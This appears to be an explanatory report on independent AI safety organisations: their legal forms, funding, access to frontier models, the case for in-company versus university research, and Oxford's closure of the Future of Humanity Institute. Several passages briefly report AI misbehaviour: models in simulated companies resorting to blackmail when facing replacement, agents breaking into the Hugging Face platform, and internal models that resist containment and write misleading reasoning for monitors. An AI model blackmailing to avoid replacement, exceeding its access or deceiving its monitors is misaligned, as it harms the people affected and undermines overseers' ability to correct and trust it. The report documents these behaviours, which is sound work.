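# Independent AI safety research organisations: structure, staffing, academic incubation and access to frontier systems

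## What independent AI safety organisations are and how they are set up

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm, through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals nobody intended, and how to prevent it. Technical researchers measure what a model can do (evaluation), examine its internal computations (interpretability), train it towards the goals its developers want (alignment) and build safeguards meant to work even if that training fails (control). The rest of the field, called AI governance, concerns laws, company policies and international agreements.

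Much AI safety research happens inside frontier companies, the firms that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An independent organisation does such research without being owned or controlled by a frontier company. Independent organisations vary a good deal. GovAI is a think tank with offices in London and Washington that advises governments and companies. LawZero, a nonprofit under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build an AI system that is safe by design. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies how much AI agents can do on their own and whether developers are on track to lose control of them.

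### Four kinds of independence

Freedom from company ownership settles less than it seems to. An organisation that no company owns may still live on company money, study only what a company lets it see, or need a company's consent before it publishes. So it helps to separate four things:

- **Ownership.** No frontier company holds shares in the organisation, appoints its board or can close it.
- **Money.** The organisation could lose every payment from frontier companies and carry on.
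- **Access.** The organisation can do its research with material that anyone can get, such as public products and open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). A company cannot stop the work by refusing to cooperate.
- **Publication.** The organisation decides what it concludes and prints. A company may ask it to withhold confidential facts but cannot change or block the findings.

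METR is only partly independent of AI companies. No company owns it, and it is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts large quantities of free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. Its access to those models depends on the companies' consent. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and each could have declined.

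On paper, METR controlled the conclusions it published in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and no contract clause gave any participating company a veto. It sent the companies a draft a week before release, as a notice and not a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. But METR also wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this shaped the process. It offered participants a "silent exit" from the exercise and set a relatively high bar for contesting the redactions they requested. The need for future access was enough to soften the report slightly, and outsiders know this only because METR disclosed it.

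Other organisations balance independence and access differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley spent years on mathematics and now spends much of its effort on public argument. It needs no company's permission for this work, but the work gives it no access to unreleased models. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes a pilot in which six of the evaluation group's staff work inside OpenAI for four months and prepare two public reports. Apollo gets far more access than MIRI ever had, but only with OpenAI's permission.

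### The legal forms

An organisation's legal form determines who employs the staff, signs contracts, owns the results and can dismiss the director, though these powers get little attention until there is a dispute.

A research centre inside a university is normally not a separate legal entity. The university employs the researchers and signs the grant agreements and any contracts with AI companies. Most universities' rules also give the university ownership of the inventions and much of the software that staff produce, while academics usually keep the copyright in their papers. The director answers to a department or faculty, and the university can remove the director or close the centre. Donors and advisory boards can object but cannot overrule the university.

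Some new groups start instead under a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project without charitable status of its own, usually for a percentage fee. In the fullest version, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which employs the staff, signs contracts and owns the results. The sponsor's board could in principle dismiss the project's leader, but sponsors seldom interfere in the research, and both sides often expect the project to leave eventually. In a lighter version, the project is a separate legal entity that hires staff and signs contracts itself, and the sponsor only passes on grants.

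When Apollo left its fiscal sponsor in January 2026 to become a company, it had to buy the intellectual property it wanted to take with it. It hired an outside firm to value the property and paid the nonprofit that price (Apollo Research, 2026). Otherwise, the charity would have given a private business assets that donors had paid for.

A standalone charity employs its own staff, signs its own contracts and owns its results, and its board appoints and dismisses the director. In the United States the usual form is the 501(c)(3), named after the section of the tax code that exempts it from income tax. It has no owners. In many such charities the board also chooses its own successors, which protects the charity from takeover but leaves few people able to correct it. The law forbids the charity to pay out its surplus to insiders. If it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable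 or public purpose.

British charities work in much the same way, but have trustees, usually unpaid, instead of directors. In Canada, a group first incorporates as a not-for-profit corporation, whose members elect the directors, and may then apply to the tax authority for registration as a charity. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes LawZero as a Canadian nonprofit corporation, incorporated in May 2025. An organisation can also have legal entities in more than one country. GovAI, for example, is an American 501(c)(3) whose British subsidiary is a company limited by guarantee, which has guarantors instead of shareholders.

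A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Like a charity, it can employ staff, sign contracts and own property, and its board can dismiss the chief executive. But shareholders elect the board, so investors gain votes. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors must balance the public purpose against shareholders' returns. Only shareholders with a minimum holding, not the public the company is supposed to benefit, can sue directors for failing to do so.

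Apollo Research tried to make up for this weakness when it adopted the form. It reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Since the board had three seats at the time of the change, the other two directors could outvote him by simple majority. The seat ensures that a board member will raise objections on behalf of the mission, but further rules are needed to make those objections binding. Apollo said it was still working on additional governance mechanisms.

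### A short history

MIRI, the oldest of these organisations, began as an attempt to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a real problem, and the institute turned most of its research to alignment. It took its present name in 2013 and worked on the mathematical foundations of alignment until about 2018. By 2020 its leaders had grown pessimistic about their own research directions. MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development until someone solves the alignment problem.

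AI safety research gained a university base in 2005, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. The university closed the institute in 2024. GovAI began at Yale University in 2016 under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018, and left Oxford in 2021 to become a standalone charity.

OpenAI also started as a nonprofit, in 2015, with the mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Its later history is the main reason people in the field distrust assurances about structure. In 2019, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to help it scale up research and deployment. The subsidiary was "capped-profit", meaning that investors' earnings were limited. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group,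 with ordinary shares and no cap. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued over its shift away from its original form. A jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Three weeks later, OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*).

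People disagree about how much of the founding form survives. The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. This power comes from a special class of shares, separate from its 26 per cent stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole stake and still control the board. They belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI and present this as a risk that investors should hear about, though someone who cares mostly about the mission might find it reassuring.

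The Foundation has the legal power to overrule the company, but most of its directors would be overruling a board on which they also sit. By the count of the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the Foundation's eleven directors in autumn 2026 were not also on the company's board. They were the computer scientist Zico Kolter and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation had appointed that September, about six weeks before a deadline in its agreement with California.

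Charity law affected OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's first plan would have reduced the nonprofit to a minority shareholder. Because OpenAI held charitable assets, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had standing to object, and the nonprofit kept control. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation of a year and a half and "concessions" on the use of charitable assets and the priority of safety. An ordinary company would not have faced such an inquiry. Still, OpenAI had gone from a nonprofit research laboratory to one of the most valuable companies in the world.

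In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google's conventional corporation, OpenAI's changing forms and Anthropic's public benefit corporation with its separate trust, and argues that all three end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest. Lévesque attributes this to the cost of training and running frontier models, which forces companies to keep raising money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

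If commercial pressure comes from the cost of models, a charity with thirty researchers and no frontier model to train should face much less of it. The pressure would grow if the charity came to need large computers or paying customers. That is some reason to watch Apollo, which now has investors and is building a product to monitor AI agents, more closely than MIRI.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought public attention and, with it, a new type of organisation, the outside evaluator. METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that Christiano had founded. METR's *Updates* records that this incubation ended in December 2023 with a spin-out, in which a hosted group becomes a separate legal body. METR then received its first large institutional funding. According to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), a collaborative funding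 initiative raised about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. Apollo appeared in 2023 and tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Unlike MIRI's mathematicians, who had never needed anything from a frontier company, the evaluators needed access to unreleased models, so the terms of access became a central concern of the field.

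More recently founded organisations have returned to research aimed at new designs. LawZero grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, in 2025, and a Gates Foundation grant that August brought the total it had raised to over $35 million. Canada and Germany have since committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, which frees LawZero from market pressure and makes the two governments its largest backers. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan have set up the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to do so. They hope to replace repeated patching of AI systems with definitions and guarantees established in advance, as their own field did for encryption. Smaller groups also train newcomers. Apart Research's *About Apart* reports more than 8,700 participants in its short research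 events and names eight staff, who run the events alongside Apart's own evaluations.

### Seven organisations compared

The details below come mainly from the organisations' own sites. LawZero's staff figure comes from press reports from February 2026, when it planned to grow to more than 100 people. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

| Organisation | Began | Host | Legal form in 2026 | Main income | Latest indication of size |
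|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | None | US 501(c)(3) charity | Donations | — |
| GovAI | 2016 | Yale, then Oxford | US 501(c)(3) charity with a UK subsidiary | Donations | Over 100 full-time fellows a year |
| METR | 2022 | Alignment Research Center | US nonprofit | Donations | 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | A fiscal sponsor | Public benefit corporation | Investment, some philanthropy | Six staff in the OpenAI pilot alone |
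| LawZero | 2025 | Mila | Canadian nonprofit corporation | Government commitments, donations | About 30 staff |
| Apart Research | — | — | Nonprofit | — | Eight named staff |
| RESI | Newly formed | None | US nonprofit | — | Three founders |

Independent AI safety organisations have dozens of staff at most, while frontier companies employ thousands. Because there are so few researchers to place, it matters more which kind of institution should house this research and on what terms it should deal with the companies. People who agree about nearly everything else disagree about this.

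In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees. Others could accept this diagnosis but prefer a different arrangement. If the dangerous behaviour first appears where only insiders can see it, perhaps the researchers should be company employees, who would not have to negotiate access. Or perhaps evaluators who depend on a company for access give up too much independence, and the research should be done in universities or publicly funded institutes, where it needs no company's permission.

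## The case for doing safety research inside the companies

People who do safety research inside a frontier company usually start by arguing that they can see things outsiders cannot. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains and tests. An outside researcher can study such a model only if Anthropic agrees.

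In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (February 2026), OpenAI argues that some alignment research needs frontier models and a great deal of computing power, which independent researchers often lack. The company also wants safety work closely tied to building and releasing models, so that problems come up early.

Safety researchers inside a company can also influence what it releases. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that reviews the company's own reports on what its models can do and how well its safeguards work. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* he calls this a "second line of defense", because one group runs the tests and builds the protections and his group looks for flaws in both. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. By early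 September the company was preparing a broad release, with the strongest cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Neither an independent organisation nor OpenAI's safety staff could have ordered that delay, but the safety staff work for the people who could.

### Carlsmith and Karnofsky

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is one of the fullest published accounts of a decision to do safety work inside a company. Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, writing about the risks of advanced AI. He left in November 2025 to help design the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He thought his background suited the task, and he wanted to learn how his rather abstract picture of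 alignment would fare in practice.

His case for Anthropic as a whole is that frontier companies are unusually well placed to study alignment on the strongest models and publish the results, demonstrate alarming behaviour, and give regulators credible evidence of danger. He thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race between companies, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the current landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing.

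Carlsmith also argues that someone can do good inside a company that does harm overall, so a judgment about Anthropic does not settle whether a job there does good. Some people in the field think the priority should be restraining AI development, preferably from outside the companies. He agrees that restraint matters a great deal. But most plans for a pause use the time to make AI safer, so somebody has to do that research, and a company can support restraint by sharing what it knows. He is wary of any argument that depends on Anthropic doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost.

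Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who joined Anthropic in 2025, made a more strategic case that July in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He described three ways in which a competitive frontier company can reduce risk:

- It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to trick a model into breaking its rules.
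- It can gain recruits by being seen as responsible, which pushes rivals to compete on safety.
- It can tell the world how powerful models behave, in tests and in ordinary use.

Karnofsky compares the first to campaigns for cage-free eggs. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy aimed to improve animals' conditions, without expecting those conditions to become good. They asked food companies for pledges that cost little and helped many animals, and got results much faster than they could have through legislation.

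Critics reply that Anthropic's efforts to stay competitive speed up the race it worries about. Karnofsky answers that many developers do not want to slow down, because they do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. If every cautious person left the industry, he expects progress would slow only slightly, and the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent.

In early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). A rival filled the gap at once, as Karnofsky would predict. But it was rewarded for doing so, which weakens his argument about a race to the top.

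### Fellowships, grants and credits for outsiders

Companies also share some of their resources with people they do not employ. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025, and that over 65 per cent of them have published work from it. OpenAI started a pilot fellowship in September 2026, with optional desk space in Berkeley (OpenAI, 2026). Both companies also give out credits, which are prepaid use of their models. The terms are in Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* and on OpenAI's grants site. Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller developer, offers larger amounts of credit on its training service, Tinker (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

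| Programme | Support | Models | Who sets the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | $3,850 a week in the mid-2026 cohorts, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, for four months | Mostly public and open-weight models | Anthropic mentors pitch ideas; fellows choose one and shape it |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring for just under five months | Credits, but no access to internal systems | OpenAI names priority areas |
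| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | $1,000 in credits, rarely more | Standard public models | Anthropic supports topics it considers high priority |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year | Public models | OpenAI lists areas of interest and welcomes others |
| Thinking Machines Lab grants | Up to $50,000 in credits | Open-weight models | Applicants, with suggestions from the company |

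None of these programmes offers access to nonpublic models, which insiders say is the main reason to work inside a company. Anthropic reserves those models for a very few partners who test them before release. Recipients of its credits must also follow the ordinary usage policy, which is a problem for researchers whose work consists of provoking models into bad behaviour. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption. Others can apply to a separate scheme that rewards people for finding ways to provoke such behaviour.

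Even so, fellows have done well with public tools. One group placed 16 frontier models from several developers in simulated companies and found that some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Another found that a model can pass on a preference, such as a liking for owls, through training data made up only of numbers. A fellow's method for blocking new attacks on Claude became a key part of the safeguards on Anthropic's more capable models. This record weakens the case for doing safety research inside the companies, since much of this work needed money and good supervision more than secret models. The case is stronger for research on training runs and on models that companies don't release.

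Companies also use fellowships to recruit. More than 35 per cent of past Anthropic fellows went on to work on safety at the company full time. The programme has also expanded beyond safety in the narrow sense. The tracks that USC Viterbi (2026) lists for January 2027 include reinforcement learning and "ML Systems & Performance", which could just as easily make models more capable.

Both companies expect their fellows to produce a public result, such as a paper, but neither promises in its fellowship description that fellows may publish over its objections. OpenAI has accepted such terms elsewhere. In November 2026 it gave $2 million to a research network on AI and children, whose teams control their conclusions and may publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*.

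OpenAI also gave up control over topics when it granted $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute chooses the projects, which typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection. OpenAI's reason for the grant also limits the case for doing safety research inside companies. It says that frontier companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of inquiry, and that outsiders are needed for theory and for ideas that fit no company's plans. The fund has closed to applications, and according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

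### Equity, deadlines and sign-off

The most common objection to safety research inside the companies is that the researchers have a financial stake in the outcome. Frontier companies pay their staff partly in shares, so a safety researcher who concludes that a model should not ship may lose money, perhaps a great deal, if the company agrees. Outside investors in AI have a similar interest but, as Carlsmith points out, much less say over the decision.

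Carlsmith accepted Anthropic's shares for the time being. He plans to manage his finances so that he could leave, or the shares could lose value, without causing him hardship, and he admits that some risk of bias remains. Some of his colleagues say that shares hardly affect their thinking, and that friends, colleagues and the wish to keep a good job distort judgement far more. They may well be right, although people are poor judges of what influences them. But it is a strange defence, because those pressures also come with the job.

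Several employees point to the money they plan to give away, and Anthropic matches some of these gifts. A pledge removes much of the personal gain, but the donor still wants the shares to rise so that there is more to give. Paying safety staff the same total in cash instead of shares would remove that incentive, though a comfortable salary can also make people reluctant to challenge their employer.

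An employee who owns shares and calls for a costly delay is visibly arguing against their own financial interest, which may persuade colleagues who also own shares. The public is harder to convince, since many people already suspect that companies talk about danger to help sell their products.

Outside organisations do not escape this entirely. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the funder's next wave of money was waiting on the AI companies' stock market listings. But Redwood's staff, unlike the companies' staff, do not decide whether a model ships.

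Commercial pressure can also lead companies to take greater risks without anyone behaving badly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon did not think Anthropic was cutting corners but, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, worried that competition could eventually push even a careful company to accept greater risks. Another researcher, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

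Company review restricts publication less than it may sound. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he needs its sign-off only for public writing about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. Anthropic does not silence all dissent either. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon's warning while still working there. But the company can still veto what Carlsmith writes about his work, the subject on which he will have the most inside knowledge. He also expects informal pressure, and says he would treat a serious loss of freedom to write as a strong reason to leave.

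### The Superalignment team

A company can also close a safety team. In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that the team had struggled to get computing power.

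No single team replaced it. OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups and put John Schulman, another co-founder, in charge of alignment research. Schulman left for Anthropic that August. OpenAI's board also formed a safety and security committee. The company later dissolved its AGI-readiness team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, which cites an investigation by The New Yorker. OpenAI announced the fellowship, which is for outsiders, hours after that investigation appeared. By February 2026, it had also dismantled its mission alignment team (Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026)).

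OpenAI could fairly reply that it continued doing safety research, and that researchers spread across the company work more closely with the models. But a separate team has a budget that its leader can defend, and people notice when the company fails to deliver it. Leike's remaining leverage was to leave and say why. He continued similar work at Anthropic and now mentors its fellows.

### Staff doubts in November 2026

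In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that had already found significant concern among workers at leading AI companies. Since then, the companies' internal models have moved further ahead of their public ones.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safely released. The models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff think the problem is fixable, some would keep the best models for internal use only, and others would stop training new ones. Several employees said executives had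 lost touch with how serious the risks are, and researchers feared that executives would put profits first.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company's responsibility starts in training. It said it may slow down or hold back even at a cost, and cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

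The sources are anonymous and nobody has counted how many employees share their view, so the report doesn't show what most staff think. It does support the claim that insiders see dangers first. But it also suggests that their influence may be limited, since people with real control over a decision seldom need to take their fears to a reporter. And if companies do keep their best models to themselves, outsiders will learn less and less about the frontier from research on public products.

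### Vouching for an employer

Even an honest researcher with full access cannot certify their own employer to the public. Hubinger's team may catch errors that no outsider would find, but when Anthropic reports that the team was satisfied, the public has only Anthropic's word for it. An outside grader such as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, would not be suspected of protecting the companies. In summer 2026 it gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C, with a D+ for both on existential safety. But its index assesses policies, governance and disclosures, and does not certify that any model is safe.

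Karnofsky conceded to Wiblin that nonprofits, though they have less capable models, can offer neutrality. He said he could not offer it himself at any organisation, because he is married to Anthropic's president. He does not think that everyone in AI safety should join a company. Carlsmith wrote his account partly so that nobody would mistake his new job for an endorsement. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, believes Anthropic could play an important part in causing this, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

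## The case for a permanent home in a university

The simplest argument for housing safety research in universities is that a university scientist who tests a company's model has the neutrality that Karnofsky attributed to nonprofits. Supporters also point to academic freedom, doctoral students, colleagues in every other discipline and standing with governments. However, Oxford closed the best-known university centre in the field, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), after 19 years, while much of its largest grant was still unspent.

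### What a university offers

Academic freedom lets academics choose their own questions and publish their conclusions without asking their employer. Carlsmith, by contrast, must ask Anthropic when he writes about his work there. In the United States, tenure protects this freedom by giving professors permanent posts that they can lose only for serious cause or in a financial emergency. Britain abolished tenure for new appointments in the late 1980s, so academics there rely on open-ended contracts, which protect them less. In both countries the protection covers individual academics rather than research centres, and many of a centre's staff are on short contracts.

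Universities also train doctoral students, who can spend years on a single problem. In 2018 FHI began funding students elsewhere in Oxford whose research fitted its own. They came from law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, who had worked there since 2006, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

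Governments listened to FHI. Eight of its people gave presentations to the British Parliament, and its founder, Nick Bostrom, briefed a United Nations committee in 2015. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to their research and how much to the Oxford name. The staff valued the name highly. The journalist Tom Ough (2024) reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that they were reluctant to leave the university even when relations with it were at their worst.

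FHI's funding gave it some distance from the companies. Up to 2016, about 60 per cent of its income came through the university's Oxford Martin School, which funds research on the problems of the century, 20 per cent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. The distance was never complete, since Elon Musk became a donor and several FHI researchers, including Jan Leike, later joined frontier companies.

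Money from elsewhere also came with conditions, so a centre can be independent of AI companies and still have little say over its agenda. Amlin paid for research on whether insurers were all relying on the same flawed models of catastrophe, which Sandberg calls useful but not a natural fit. He writes that in the early years researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

### How a university centre runs

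A centre's grants go to its university. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended almost $12 million to the University of California, Berkeley, for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). A grant application names a principal investigator, the academic responsible for the research and the spending. Most universities reserve this role for staff of a certain rank, or for those whose contracts will outlast the grant. A centre staffed mostly by junior researchers therefore depends on one or two senior people to hold its grants, and its funding is at risk if they leave.

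The department typically has to agree to a post, its grade and its place on the university's pay scale before an appointment panel chooses the candidate. FHI's panels included members of the faculty from outside the institute. Candidates' work had to make sense to them, which narrowed the choice. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy, and that the insistence on conventional academic careers sometimes blocked candidates from under-represented groups. Oxford had experts in almost every field, but an institute inside one faculty could rarely hire them.

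Most research posts are fixed-term, so the contract ends on a set date, often when the grant runs out, unless the university renews it. FHI's policy was to offer two or three years at a time because, in Sandberg's experience, dismissing anyone at Oxford was basically impossible, and short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual people. It offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of those it hired. Sandberg thinks the policy favoured people who loved the work over careerists.

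The philosopher Richard Chappell disagreed in a comment on a forum post of the report *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Pablo, 2024). He pointed out that short contracts also keep out mid-career academics, especially those with families, because they would never give up a tenured post for a temporary one. They are also the most likely to qualify as principal investigators and the hardest for a faculty to remove.

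A dean or faculty that wants to close a centre seldom has to prove that the centre has failed. Either can decline new grants, leave posts unapproved and wait for contracts to run out. Academic freedom gives the centre's staff little protection against this, because the university is not punishing anyone for what they wrote.

### The Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2019

FHI began in 2005 with money from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million. FHI's small share was enough to pay a few people for three years. It started with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and shared offices with an Oxford centre for practical ethics. The European Union funded its first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement. By July 2007 FHI had produced 40 journal papers and five books, though Sandberg admits that some of the research served the grants more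 than the mission.

AI became a main subject at FHI partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which was a bestseller in 2014. FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Its members also began to publish at mainstream AI conferences, partly to answer practitioners who doubted that AI safety had any real science in it.

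The book brought in far more money. FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under radical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 gift was the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged. Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors.

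Until then FHI had been short of money, but now it struggled to get permission to spend it. The faculty had few administrators to handle hiring, and a large part of the 2018 grant was never used. Staff invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Carrick Flynn, who handled the emails, confirmed the number in a comment under Pablo's post.

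### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising money or hiring. It sometimes made exceptions, but the freeze never really ended. Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed the faculty meant to throttle the institute.

The restrictions affected research almost at once. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, and he wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of second waves. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but part of it would have paid for outside software engineers. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened.

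FHI asked Open Philanthropy, by then its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. According to staff, the request was badly received. FHI's largest team, which worked on governance, left in 2021 and became the independent GovAI. That August, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the institute's training scheme for young researchers, also resigned. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meaning but told Ough that it set the institute back administratively by about a year.

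By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. Tanya Singh, who had run much of the administration and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that month. The faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator to replace her. FHI also lost the ability to update its own website that year.

In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, which a critic was about to make public. The university suspended him while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. The remaining staff wanted to know what would happen to them, but the university would discuss the institute's future only with Bostrom, its director. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere, and he returned to his duties.

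Senior staff had been looking for a solution throughout this period. They considered hiring a chief executive to run the institute while Bostrom directed the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded, and the staff suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics.

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned in March 2024 that FHI was closing when a university IT worker came to collect his computer. The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

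### Competing explanations

Oxford gave no real public reason for closing the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In a statement that Ough prints in full, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It acknowledged the institute's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and that the 1996 email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. FHI's own closing notice blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty.

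The freeze began more than two years before Bostrom published the email, so the email could not have caused it. The email may have made a rescue harder, though, because FHI lost its director for about seven months when it most needed someone to negotiate.

Former staff disagree about who was at fault. Flynn wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an earlier administrator who later helped found a similar centre at Cambridge, thought Bostrom's mishandling of the faculty was probably the biggest cause. He said FHI was uncooperative in his time and continued to suffer for it. Some of the faculty's complaints were petty: staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and failed to cancel a guest's SIM card, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill.

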